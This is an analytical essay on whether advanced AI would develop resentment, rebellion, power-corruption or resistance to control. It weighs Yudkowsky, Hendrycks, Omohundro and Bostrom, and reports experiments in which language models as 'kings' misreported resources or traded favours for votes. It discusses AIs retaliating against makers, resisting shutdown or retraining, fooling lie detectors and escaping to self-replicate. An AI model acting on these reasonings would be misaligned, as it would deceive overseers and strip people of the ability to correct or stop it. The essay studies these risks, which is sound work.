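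An AI could still decide that retaliation was useful. Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent argues that the AI would then build itself an instinct to retaliate, because an instinct is faster than thinking it through. This would turn a harmless calculation into something much more like human anger.

If retaliation were an instinct, the AI would hit back before it considered the consequences. If retaliation were a subgoal, the AI would hit back only when it judged that doing so served its other goals. If retaliation were a final goal, the AI might think just as carefully, but about how to hurt the attacker, and it would count her suffering as a success even if it gained nothing else.

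Yudkowsky argues that humans retaliate by instinct because evolution had no alternative. Retaliation is older than general intelligence, so the first ancestors to retaliate could not have reasoned their way to it, and genes do not store explanations. Human neurons are also slow, firing about 200 times a second, so people in a fight have to rely on responses prepared in advance.

A processor that takes two billion steps a second is fast enough to work out whether to retaliate every time. Most of its effort would go into controlling the punch or composing a rebuke. Yudkowsky guesses that an instinct for retaliation would save between 0.01 and 1 per cent of the time, perhaps a millisecond, but would sometimes make the AI retaliate when that went against its other goals. An AI that cared about traffic would judge the instinct by its effect on traffic and reject it, and would reject retaliation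 as a final goal for the same reason.

A numerical example shows how much calculation and resentment can differ. Suppose an agent loses 10 units from each attack and 8 units from retaliating, and the same attacker will have five more opportunities to attack. The chance of an attack at each opportunity is 0.5 if the agent does nothing and 0.2 if it retaliates now.

- Expected loss from further attacks without retaliation: 5 × 0.5 × 10 = 25
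- Expected loss from further attacks after retaliation: 5 × 0.2 × 10 = 10

Suppose an agent loses 8 units by retaliating against an attacker but avoids 15 units of future losses by deterring further attacks. A calculating agent retaliates because it gains 7 units overall. Deterrence saves it 3 units for each future opportunity to attack, so it will retaliate if at least three remain. If the attacker is about to leave for good and nobody else will hear of the matter, retaliation prevents no future losses, so a calculating agent does not retaliate, though a resentful one may still do so and lose the 8 units.

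People do pay to punish others even when the punishment cannot teach the person punished anything. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, had volunteers in Zurich play a game in which one player could entrust 5 Swiss francs to another. The experimenters multiplied the money by two to six, and the trustee sent back half of it, a quarter or nothing. The first player then received another 5 francs and could spend them on punishment, with each franc spent taking two from the trustee. In one version, the trustee learned whether the other player had punished him. In the other, he was never told and could not work it out from his final payment.

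The 111 men who could punish spent more on punishing unfair trustees than fair ones, even when the punishment was secret. They also punished more when a trustee had chosen to return nothing than when a computer had made the same choice for him, so envy of a richer player cannot be the whole explanation. They punished unfair trustees more when the trustees would know about it, so deterrence mattered too. Asked afterwards about their motives, the men rated deterrence 3.06 on average on a five-point scale and retribution only 1.75, although their secret punishments could not have deterred the trustees.

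### When it pays to bear a grudge

An attacker who knows how the calculating agent in this example thinks will wait until their last encounter to attack, confident that the agent won't retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by visibly giving up its freedom to choose. Robert Frank, another economist, applied the idea to emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). If everyone knows that a man will take revenge even when doing so harms him, thieves will look for another victim, and he will seldom have to take revenge.

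The numbers from the previous example show how this could appeal even to a calculating agent. Suppose that only one opportunity for attack remains. Without a commitment, the chance of an attack is 0.5 and the agent's expected loss is 5. Now suppose that the agent changes itself so that it will certainly retaliate, and that the attacker knows this, which lowers the chance to 0.2. If the attack still comes, the agent loses 10 from the attack and 8 from a pointless act of revenge. Its expected loss is therefore 0.2 × 18, or 3.6, which is 1.4 less than without the commitment. With these losses, the commitment benefits the agent whenever it brings the chance of an attack below about 0.28.

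Yudkowsky's comparison of speed with flexibility does not answer this objection. The benefit of the commitment comes before anyone throws a punch, so it doesn't depend on how fast anyone reacts. The attacker is relying on the same flexibility that Yudkowsky counts in favour of calculation.

He comes close to the point when he discusses friendship. People would rather have a friend who stays loyal in hard times than one who leaves as soon as it suits him, and since they can partly tell the two apart, loyal people have an advantage in finding friends. By the same reasoning, bullies should prefer victims who will let things go. *Punishment*, a review article, provides some experimental support for this. It describes a game in which people could punish partners who refused to help them. People spent more on punishment when future partners would hear about it, and partners were more likely to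 help someone with a reputation for punishing.

Yudkowsky thought that loyalty beyond self-interest would not arise from calculation and that programmers would have to add it. But an AI that could rewrite its own code, and prove to others that it had, might give itself loyalty to attract allies or vengefulness to deter attackers.

There are two good replies on his behalf. The first is that an AI which chose such a commitment for its benefits would presumably choose the narrowest one that worked. Human resentment is broad. People hate offenders who will never know about it, and some resent an insult for decades. An AI interested in deterrence has reason to threaten only those who can learn of the threat and might heed it. It also gains nothing by extending a new threat to old offences, because it is too late to deter them. So the AI of the familiar story, which ruins its managers' careers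 over orders they gave years earlier, would need another motive, unless it had already committed itself to retaliating when they gave the orders and they knew it.

The other reply is that the people an AI would most want to deter can often retrain it or switch it off. A threat works only if they know about it, and then they may remove it. Suppose that being shut down would be a loss of 100 for the AI. A 2 per cent chance that its makers respond to the commitment by shutting it down raises its expected loss from 3.6 to 5.6, which is more than it would expect to lose without the commitment.

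Such a threat therefore makes most sense for an AI that its makers can still hurt but can no longer remove. A superintelligent AI might pass through this stage quickly and then have simpler ways to prevent an attack. Two AIs of similar strength that worked for rival companies or states could remain in this position with each other for much longer, so they seem more likely to develop a taste for revenge against each other than against their makers.

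These replies weaken the objection but do not defeat it. Some decision theorists hold that a rational agent should carry out any threat it would have wanted to make in advance, even if it never formally committed to it. An AI that reasoned this way could retaliate even when this left it worse off, without changing its code. It could also retaliate for an offence it had never considered beforehand, if the offender could have predicted its response. But it would be punishing people because a policy of doing so deters attacks, and this gives it no reason to find service humiliating or to resent orders that do not harm its goals.

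### Minds without a self at the centre

In people, resentment also depends on caring about oneself. An insult hurts someone because it is aimed at them. Yudkowsky argues that evolution added this concern for oneself to the mind and that intelligence does not require it.

Yudkowsky calls goals observer-centred when they are built around the agent's own survival, status and benefit. Natural selection acted mainly on individuals, so it produced animals whose goals centre on themselves. Even their kindness goes mostly to relatives and to partners who may return the favour. Human goals have much the same structure from one person to the next, except that each person's goals centre on that person. Yudkowsky imagines someone pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning round to see what is behind it. Asked about its own welfare, it replies, "The welfare of what?" A more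 mature AI would understand the question and still see no reason to care.

An AI like this might repair its code and guard its memory because it needs them, as a writer looks after a laptop without thinking the laptop's welfare matters. It could also resist being switched off so that it can finish a task. This is a separate danger and doesn't require any self-regard.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not come to value itself as a whole just because its goals are part of it. If that were the reason for selfishness, the AI would come to value its goal system, not the whole AI. Humans value the whole person because the whole person is what reproduces. This argument rules out only one way that self-regard might arise without evolution. Programmers could still put it there deliberately or train it in by mistake.

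Another objection is that any intelligent being will seek pleasure and avoid pain, and will therefore be selfish. Yudkowsky replies that an AI could learn from accidents and protect its injuries without suffering. Suppose an AI is crossing a room, gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It can reason that the distraction delayed it, pay less attention in future to whatever distracted it, and give more weight to the part of its thinking that had suggested watching the floor. If it has broken a toe, it can keep weight off the toe because a worse fracture would make it harder to cross other rooms.

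This shows that an AI could function without pain, at least if it can inspect and adjust its own thinking as deliberately as Yudkowsky imagines. But developers now train AI systems largely through automatic feedback, which changes a system without the system deciding to change. That is closer to how pain works in animals, but the resemblance doesn't show that the system feels anything.

According to Yudkowsky, an obedient AI would have no selfishness to overcome. An altruistic person does have to overcome a pull towards his own interests, so people imagine that the AI must be doing the same and fear that it might one day give in and revolt. Yudkowsky agrees that keeping a selfish mind enslaved would be untenable, especially if it could rewrite itself. He would therefore share much of the worry about keeping an AI in servitude if it did turn out to have observer-centred goals.

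Yudkowsky also warns against making AIs selfish on purpose, for example in the hope that they would be more efficient or better company. Other instincts hold human selfishness in check, and people who threatened their group often suffered for it. An AI whose only final goal was its own preservation would have none of these limits. He writes that it would be selfish "like a bacterium is selfish". McCullough and colleagues' account of revenge suggests a similar danger, since a programmer who copied the human urge to retaliate but left out forgiveness would produce something considerably worse than a resentful human.

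### The tribal chief and the principled rebel

Yudkowsky's case against expecting an AI to rebel follows from his case against expecting it to feel resentment. For millions of years, he argues, politics within the group did much to determine who ate and who got the best mates. People therefore evolved emotions that made them notice exploitation, resent it, resent low status and overthrow the chief if they got the chance, or, as he corrects himself, *replace* the chief. An AI whose ancestors never competed for food or mates would have no reason to mind its low rank or want a higher one.

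In Boehm's account of foraging bands, the rebels have better motives. They want to stop anyone from dominating them, and no one need take the offender's place. But his account leads to much the same conclusion about AI, because both accounts explain rebellion by a long history of living in groups whose members competed for the same things and could gain by joining forces against the strongest. According to the theory of anger, people also tend to keep quiet when they are weak, which may be why rebels wait for an opportunity.

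Some rebels don't have the hidden, burning resentment that Yudkowsky thinks the word "rebellion" implies. Suppose an officer seizes power in a coup and orders a tax clerk to hand over the records. The clerk refuses because he thinks the officer has no right to govern. He is a rebel even if he bears the officer no grudge and has no ambition to run the country.

An AI could do likewise if its developers had taught it which authorities are legitimate. Yudkowsky's own design leaves room for something similar, since he wanted a truly perfect Friendly AI to do the right thing even if all of its programmers were wrong about what that was. An AI that refuses one bad instruction may still accept that its programmers are in charge. But if it concluded that they had lost any right to direct it, for example because they were helping the officer with his coup, it would be rebelling without any tribal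 instincts. The argument from evolution shows that AIs have no natural tendency to rebel out of wounded pride, but it does not cover a rebellion that follows from what people taught them.

Yudkowsky is also too confident about how a hostile AI would talk. He guarantees that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about how humans, like the dinosaurs, have had their time. This is reasonable for an AI that programmers write from scratch, but language models are trained on many such speeches and can produce one on request.

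### Whether competition would breed selfish AIs

If selection gave humans these motives, it might give them to AIs as well. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this process has already begun. Natural selection needs only variation, a way for new versions to inherit features from old ones, and differences in how widely versions spread, so it can happen without DNA. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many kinds, base new models on earlier ones and copy whatever succeeds. Competing companies and armies are under pressure to use the systems that get results, even if those systems deceive people or gain power at their expense. Hendrycks expects selfish AIs to do well under this pressure. By "selfish" he means that they promote their own spread at the expense of others, not that they have any particular feeling.

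The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI development looks much more like the domestication of animals. Boudry summarises their case in an essay for Human Progress. People decide which domestic animals breed, rather than leaving it to survival in the wild, and AI developers similarly choose which systems to copy. Developers select for cooperativeness, friendliness and obedience, so the resulting systems should be more like sheepdogs than wolves.

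Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that if programmers bred AIs by giving them mental tests and copying the best performers, selfishness would spread only if it improved the scores. An AI that already wanted to do well for its makers' sake would gain nothing by also wanting to do well for its own. But he did not expect the process to preserve friendliness. If the AIs' goals could mutate, he thought the likely winner would be neither rebellious nor loyal, because its final goal would be to solve whatever problem it was tested on.

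Boudry's own example both supports the domestication argument and shows its limits. He mentions in passing that developers have selected ChatGPT and other language models even for obsequiousness, which is a long way from a struggle for dominance. Yet few people want an adviser who flatters them, and a system can become one because users reward flattery in the moment. Human selection produces what people reward, which may differ from what they want. Another limit is that dog breeders live with their dogs and see how they behave from day to day. AI developers have to rely much more on tests, so they may select a system that behaves well only when it is being tested.

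AI companies, as the breeders, are also under competitive pressure. A company may prefer a cautious AI that stops to ask permission, but it could lose customers to a rival whose AI works through the night without asking. Each company would still choose its own systems deliberately, but competition would narrow its options. Hendrycks's argument is strongest here because it applies even if AIs never escape human control, as long as the humans in control compete.

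Boudry and Hendrycks both make concessions. Boudry accepts that AIs would probably become ruthless if people made them compete without supervision in a truly Darwinian contest. He cites the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a fenced-off factory in which millions of robots fight for control and the winners reproduce. Boudry calls this reckless, but thinks AIs are more likely to escape, copy themselves and combine in the wild, "going feral" as farm animals sometimes do. He therefore thinks that self-replicating AIs should probably be banned. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as inevitable. He recommends that developers design AIs' motives carefully and limit what they can do, and that institutions encourage cooperation. These recommendations assume that people can still influence what selection favours.

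The remaining dispute is mostly factual. Domestication is the better comparison if humans continue to decide which AIs get copied and can see what they are choosing, but Hendrycks has the better case if AIs spread without permission or competition leaves developers little choice. The answer could change over time, and a single escaped system that copied itself successfully would matter more than many well-behaved ones that stayed put.

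Even feral AIs would not necessarily be resentful. Boudry compares the survivors of such a process to a hardy weed, which resists every attempt to get rid of it. A weed can do this without resenting the gardener. Selection for survival alone favours persistence, and a tendency to retaliate would help only if the AIs met repeatedly, recognised one another, could hurt one another, and changed their behaviour when hurt. AIs that traded with each other over the internet might meet all of these conditions. Humans would be part of the same system only while they could help or harm the AIs.

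Human ancestors, however, evolved the urge to retaliate long before they could reason about deterrence, while these AIs could reason about it from the beginning. Selection would favour a built-in grudge over case-by-case calculation only if other agents could recognise the grudge and left the AI alone because of it.

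## Tyranny: whether power would corrupt an AI

Many revolutionaries have promised to rule for the people and then ruled for themselves. Some lied from the start, but others seem to have been sincere until they gained power. People who expect an AI to become a tyrant often have the sincere ones in mind. They think unchecked power will corrupt an AI even if its makers give it good intentions. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection made humans corruptible by power, and that an AI would therefore not be corrupted in this way.

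### The honest revolutionary

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagines four equally able people competing to be chief of a tribe twenty thousand years ago. The first admits he wants the perks. The second wants to help the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to help, and sincerely but wrongly believes he would do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks, but lies and says she expects to do better than the others.

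A candidate who admits he wants power for its perks gives nobody a reason to support him, and a modest candidate has nothing special to promise. A liar can make grand promises, but she may give herself away, because people evolved to detect lies. A candidate who overrates himself believes his own grand promises, so he wins the most supporters. If influence brought more descendants, selection would have favoured people who overrate themselves in this way. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs observer-biased. People who hold them seek power while sincerely thinking that they seek it for the good of others.

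This explains how a sincere person gains power, but not why he then abuses it. Yudkowsky later added that people have also inherited a liking for power that they may not notice until they have some. A young revolutionary believes that the old rulers are corrupt and that his tribe needs him. When he wins, he finds that he enjoys ruling, and he thinks his work has earned his children a larger share of the meat. He inherited this reaction from ancestors who left more children because of it, but he doesn't know why it exists. His ignorance helped him win support, because he had no selfish plan to hide.

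In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that if someone feels certain his tribe would benefit from his seizing power, his certainty is poor evidence, because human brains tend to produce it whether or not the belief is true. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would be good for the tribe. The rule is sensible for people who can't reliably recognise the exceptions, though it sounds paradoxical.

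He does not apply the rule to a society of AIs that judge such things accurately. He writes that a Friendly AI being corrupted by power would be "like it starting to bleed red blood". He regards the tendency to be corrupted by power, like the tendency to retaliate, as a complex adaptation that an AI would not acquire by accident.

But self-serving bias is only one reason to distrust one's own judgement about taking power. An AI might overestimate the benefits of its being in power because its designers specified human welfare badly, or because it learned from people who praised its plans too readily. It would then be as confident and as mistaken as the revolutionary. Its makers would need good evidence that its judgement was accurate before they exempted it from the rule.

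### Whether training could create the same bias

Yudkowsky thinks that an AI without evolved political instincts is as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in favour of itself. He concedes that a fault is more likely to involve something inside the AI than a random tadpole. For instance, an AI might start to value the internal signal that is supposed to indicate success. But he sees no reason why such a fault would grow into the human pattern of bias towards oneself.

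According to Yudkowsky, evolving self-serving beliefs in AIs would require three conditions:

- *Social situations*, in which the AIs can compete and cooperate.
- *Political situations*, in which they can lie or tell the truth.
- *An equivalent of facial features*, meaning outward signs that vary with how far a speaker believes what he says and that he cannot easily fake.

He thought that these conditions could not come together by accident, and that creating them deliberately would be extraordinarily reckless.

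Developers now train language models partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and raters can prefer an answer because it is persuasive. This training roughly meets the social and political conditions, since answers compete for approval and can be true or false. Direct competition for an audience meets them more closely. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) cites work by El and Zou (2025) in which language models competing for audiences became deceptive, and the deception improved their scores.

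A rater sees only text, so a model has almost nothing like a face that could give away a lie. If it can write falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths, it gains nothing by believing them. Rewarding persuasion should therefore tend to produce a model that lies knowingly, much like the candidate who lied about her expectations.

Developers might supply the missing condition while trying to make AI honest. Researchers have tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it believes what it writes. If developers penalised a model whenever such a detector flagged a lie, the model could avoid the penalty by becoming honest, by learning to fool the detector, or by coming to believe its own exaggerations. The last possibility is speculative, but it would reproduce the pressure that favoured the sincere candidate. Even then, a model that overrated itself would not necessarily want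 luxuries or obedience, though it might hold on to power because it overestimated how well it governed.

### How well the account fits humans

Yudkowsky allows that readers may call his account a just-so story, a plausible tale about the past that is hard to test. He also raises a more serious difficulty. Hunter-gatherer bands, as Boehm describes them, stop anyone from rising far above the rest, so there would have been almost no successful despots for selection to favor. The account can still hold if influential members of a band gained slightly more food or better mates. But then it mainly explains a taste for small privileges, and it is a further guess that the same taste explains palaces and secret police.

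Psychologists have studied the narrower question of whether power changes how people behave. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) argues that power makes people pursue rewards and act on impulse, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats. It describes an unpublished experiment by Ward and Keltner that put students in groups of three and randomly chose one to grade the other two. When the experimenters brought in a plate of five biscuits, the graders were more likely to take a second one and ate more messily. These are minor behaviors, so the experiment is weak evidence that power leads to tyranny.

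DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* that the effect of power depends on how much a person cares about being moral. They surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students, who wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more improved the student's chance of winning a $100 lottery, but the lottery would be cancelled if the group took too much. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Of those who had written about having power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5 points and those who cared a lot took about 5.5.

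Remembering a moment of power is a weak substitute for having it, and some results from this method have not been replicated. An earlier experiment found that such memories made people worse at taking another person's point of view, but *Many Labs 3* (2016), a replication with about twenty participant pools, did not find this effect.

A better test is to give people real power over money. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a 2011 experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker in which one member of each four-person group was a "king", who moved last and could take as much as he liked of what was left. In 19 groups, the money began as a common pool of $120. In another 19, each member began with $30 and chose how much to put into a group fund. The payoffs were equivalent, but kings took an average of $18.16 from the common pool and only $0.63 from the fund. Both sets of kings had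 the same power, so a general appetite for exploiting others does not explain the difference. Kings seem to have been much less willing to take what others had contributed.

These results fit the idea that power frees people to act on what they already care about, including their scruples, at least as well as they fit the idea that power corrupts everyone. An AI that gained power could likewise change its behaviour without developing any new desire. Its makers would then see goals that it previously had reason to hide or no means to pursue.

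### Despots who need no special appetite

Lack of accountability can explain much despotism. An official who takes bribes once the auditors leave may always have wanted money, and only the risk of punishment has changed. This explanation applies directly to an AI that has a goal in conflict with human interests and has been held back by fear of correction. If an AI has no such goal, removing oversight gives it no reason to behave worse.

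Contests for power may also select ruthless people. A candidate who refuses to bribe, threaten or kill is at a disadvantage against rivals who will do all of these, so despots may have been unusually ruthless before they took office. Whether this applies to an AI depends on how it gains power. If people choose one AI from many to run a ministry, they will tend to choose one that seems trustworthy, though it may not be. An AI that takes control against people's will has at least shown that its goals allow this, so people should expect it to behave worse than an AI picked at random, even if power has not changed it.

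Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) explain bad government by how many supporters a ruler needs. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, they assume that leaders want to stay in office. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

A simplified example shows why the size of the coalition matters. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. He can give it to his coalition in cash or build a water system worth $50 to every inhabitant.

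- With a coalition of 1,000, each member would get $100,000 in cash, so they prefer cash.
- With a coalition of 5 million, each would get only $20, so they prefer the water system.
- The two options are equally good for a coalition of 2 million, since 100 million ÷ 2 million = 50.

A ruler can also use small rewards to keep a small coalition loyal if it is drawn from a large selectorate. If the ruler needs only 1,000 of a million possible supporters, someone who deserts to a challenger has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of a place in the new coalition.

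Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors use Leopold II as an example. As king of the Belgians he needed fairly broad support, and Belgium carried out social reforms during his reign. In the Congo, which he owned personally, he depended on very few people, and his agents used killing and mutilation to force the inhabitants to collect rubber. The same man ruled both places, so his character cannot explain the contrast.

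A superintelligent AI with its own machines might not need a human coalition. It would then have no generals to bribe or rivals to terrorise, so some familiar causes of tyranny would disappear. But it would have no political reason to build the water system either. The theory predicts little about a ruler who needs nobody's support, and how such a ruler behaved would depend on its own goals.

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion about friendship. He argued that any intelligent agent has reason to cooperate with others who can help or hurt it, even if its final goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake. This reason lasts only while the others are roughly its equals. He therefore thought programmers should make an AI's goodwill towards humans unconditional, instead of relying on an exchange of favours. He warned that an AI that was only an ally might reward humanity with 1 per cent of the galaxy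 and keep the rest.

### Language models in charge

Several experiments have given language models authority over others. Borah had eleven models play versions of the common-pool game. Four copies of a model share $120, and what they leave at the end of a round doubles, up to $120. The game lasts 12 rounds but ends early if less than $12 remains. Each copy earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

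In a single round, an agent that takes another $3 gains 1 and loses 0.75 from its share of the remainder, so it earns more by taking more. Over 12 rounds, it can earn more by leaving some of the pool to grow. A king who takes all $120 at the start earns 40 and destroys the pool. If the others take nothing and he takes $60 a round, he earns 20 from what he takes and 15 from his share of the rest, and the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. He earns 420 over 12 rounds. Even a completely selfish king in that position should leave half the pool each time until the last round.

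Borah ran each version five times per model. A "boss" moves last but has the same limit as everyone else, while a "king" moves last and has no limit. In the final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool, and can lie. For six of the models, the number of games that lasted all 12 rounds was:

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
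| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The kings who could lie misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most models understated it, which encourages the others to take less and leaves more for the king.

Much of this apparent tyranny was bad play. With GPT-4o-mini as king, the game collapsed almost at once and the four agents earned 42 in total, compared with 1,032 as equals. Restraint does not prove kindness either, since a patient selfish king would also have had to hold back for the pool to refill when the others were already taking a moderate amount every round. In the surviving GPT-4o game that Borah illustrates, where the others did this, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. The models were probably not just acting out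 stories about kings, because replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels changed little in the two models Borah checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

An experiment with paid managers comes closer to testing whether models want authority for its own sake. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five agents contribute tokens to a shared project. In most versions, a manager could reward or punish the workers, and in many of these the agents elected the manager every five rounds. When the job paid five extra tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models began offering private deals, such as favours for votes. Claude and Qwen models already offered such deals without the salary and did so more with it, while GPT-4o never did. When the manager instead lost three tokens a round, deal-making fell.

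An agent that enjoyed command should still want the job when it costs something. These models had instructions to maximise their own earnings, and most of them treated the job as a source of income. In groups where every member was the same model, elected managers lost none of 27 elections, but the challengers split the opposing vote, so this doesn't show that managers clung to power. Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials of each set-up and gave no estimates of variance, so small differences could be chance.

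S P and Kumaraguru gave language models roles such as the treasury or parliament in simulated governments, and used another language model as a judge to look for abuses. They labelled the three systems communist, socialist and federal, but these were simplified designs that differed in how they concentrated and supervised authority. With GPT-5-mini, the judge found at least one direct abuse of authority, such as an exchange of favours, in 75 per cent of communist runs, 30 per cent of socialist runs and 41.7 per cent of federal runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 10, 0 and 60 per cent. With one small Qwen model, the judge found such abuse in every run of all three systems.

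S P and Kumaraguru conclude that, apart from models that almost always fail, the structure of government matters more than the choice of model. The results only partly support this. Both models did best under the socialist design, where oversight was more widely shared, but they disagreed about which design was worst. Excluding the models that almost always fail also removes the cases where the choice of model matters most. Judging by the percentages, many settings probably had only about ten runs.

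Role-play may explain more of the results of an older experiment. In *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues had one model play a prison guard and another a prisoner. Guards sometimes became abusive even when the instructions gave neither agent a personality. But the set-up copied the Stanford prison experiment, and some instructions said so or warned of abusive language, so the models had strong hints about how such a story goes. Wording also matters in simpler tests. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) examined games in which a model alone decides how to split a sum of money, and found that sensitivity to the prompt is a persistent problem.

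None of these experiments directly tested corruption in Yudkowsky's sense, which is a change in what an agent wants after it gains power. Testing for it would require keeping a model's instructions and incentives fixed, leaving it in charge for a long time, and checking whether it served the others worse than at first or fought to keep a job that had become a burden.

### A ruler who stays kind

Power *to* is the ability to bring things about, such as a surgeon's power to remove a tumour, and it is useful for almost any goal. Power *over* is control of other agents, which a prison governor has over inmates and a despot enjoys. An AI with no desire for control could still acquire a great deal of it. If it ran all the power stations, everyone who needed electricity would depend on it, even if it never gave an order.

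The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that such dependence can make people unfree even if nobody abuses it. He uses the example of a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because the master permits it, and the master could change his mind. Pettit calls this domination, and holds that people are free only when others cannot interfere in their choices at will.

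On Pettit's view, a superintelligent AI's rule would be objectionable if people could not dismiss it, take it to court or overrule it, even if Yudkowsky is right that power could never corrupt it. Such an AI might run the economy generously and never take anything for itself. It would not be a tyrant in the ordinary sense, because it would not rule for its own benefit, but people could live as they chose only while it allowed them to.

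The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected to views like Pettit's, arguing that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. On their account, a kind master may still leave his slave less free, because the master could easily change his mind. But if the AI's goodwill were certain to last, its subjects would lose little freedom. Pettit would answer that they would still depend on the AI's will, however reliable it was.

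The dispute matters most for a perfectly reliable AI, and people may never be sure they have one. If they give up every means of correcting an AI and later discover they misjudged it, they will have no remedy. This is a good reason to keep some control over an AI, whichever philosophers are right about freedom.

### People who use AI to seize power

Whatever its explanation, the fear that rulers will abuse their power fits human beings very well, and AI could help some of them to rule. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They think that the people most likely to stage such a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development,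 strategic planning and cyber attack, and identify three risks:

- Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires.

According to the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators now need soldiers to fight and civil servants to govern. In the terms of selectorate theory, a loyal AI workforce would let a ruler govern with a much smaller coalition of supporters. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an AI without resentment, ambition or its own view of who has the right to rule might never refuse. The same lack of human political instincts that is reassuring to people who fear a machine revolt would make the AI more useful to a despot.

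Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticised Yudkowsky's plan in 2003 for neglecting politics. He argued that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. Even if well-meaning researchers made the breakthroughs, wealthy organisations would buy or seize their work, and would own the enormous computers needed to run the most powerful AIs. Companies would then build AIs to value profit, and governments would build AIs to value political and military power. He thought that only a strong public movement, leading to government regulation, could make them protect everyone's interests.

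Yudkowsky (2003) answered in an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that the main danger was people destroying the world by accident. "There is nothing to fight over," he wrote. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity, and that someone who wanted the AI to serve only himself would almost certainly lack the understanding to make it do so. He concluded that people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over who got to commit suicide.

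This reply confuses the ability to build an obedient AI with the wish to use it well. A general might know how to make an AI serve everyone and still prefer that it follow his orders. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who could master such a difficult art would use it for something so "small and mean". But an AI that reliably obeys a small group may be enough for a coup, which does not require a full understanding of human morality.

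The two men also had different kinds of AI in mind. Yudkowsky worried about a single AI that rapidly improved itself until nobody could control it. He conceded that he might regard the problem as "ordinary politics" if AI did not develop like that and officials could understand the choices that mattered. So far, AI has developed more as Hibbard expected, with large companies running the leading systems on very expensive computers and deciding how they should behave. If one of those companies could make its AI loyal to its chief executive alone, the danger would begin well before the AI became superintelligent.

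## How ordinary goals can lead an AI to resist control

An AI that was completely loyal to one chief executive might still refuse to let anyone else switch it off, because it can't carry out his orders when it isn't running. It could do this without resenting anybody or wanting power for its own sake. The same reasoning applies to an AI that forecasts the weather or counts grains of sand, and it is the basis of the best-known argument that a superintelligent AI would resist control.

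### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted that unless its designers were very careful, this robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

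Bostrom prefers the term "convergent instrumental goals" to "drives" because "drive" suggests that the AI feels an urge. Most people have good reason to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Convergent instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The three that matter most for human control are staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and gaining resources.

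The AI that counts sand on Boracay can count more sand if it is still running next month, so it has a reason to keep running. To have this reason, it needs only a goal that extends into the future and a situation in which its own work makes success more likely. To act on the reason, it must also understand that people could switch it off, have some way to stop them, and expect the benefits of stopping them to outweigh the drawbacks. As Bostrom points out, survival in the ordinary sense may not matter much to software. If the makers are about to replace the AI with an exact copy that will carry on counting, the original has no reason to object.

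Suppose the makers lose interest in sand and want to retrain the AI to count birds. The retrained AI would be content with birds, but the present AI must decide whether to cooperate, and it judges the future by its present goal. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that an arsonist wants to turn into one that burns books. This reasoning applies only to final goals, because a sensible agent revises its subgoals all the time. It also assumes that the AI is sure what its final goals are. An AI that suspected its makers had described their wishes badly might welcome a correction.

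Even an AI that is sure of its goals may have reasons to change them. Bostrom notes that an agent might make itself value keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. Omohundro says an agent might adopt a taste for revenge as a deterrent, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. An AI might also delete part of a very long list of goals to save storage, if it expects never to need that part.

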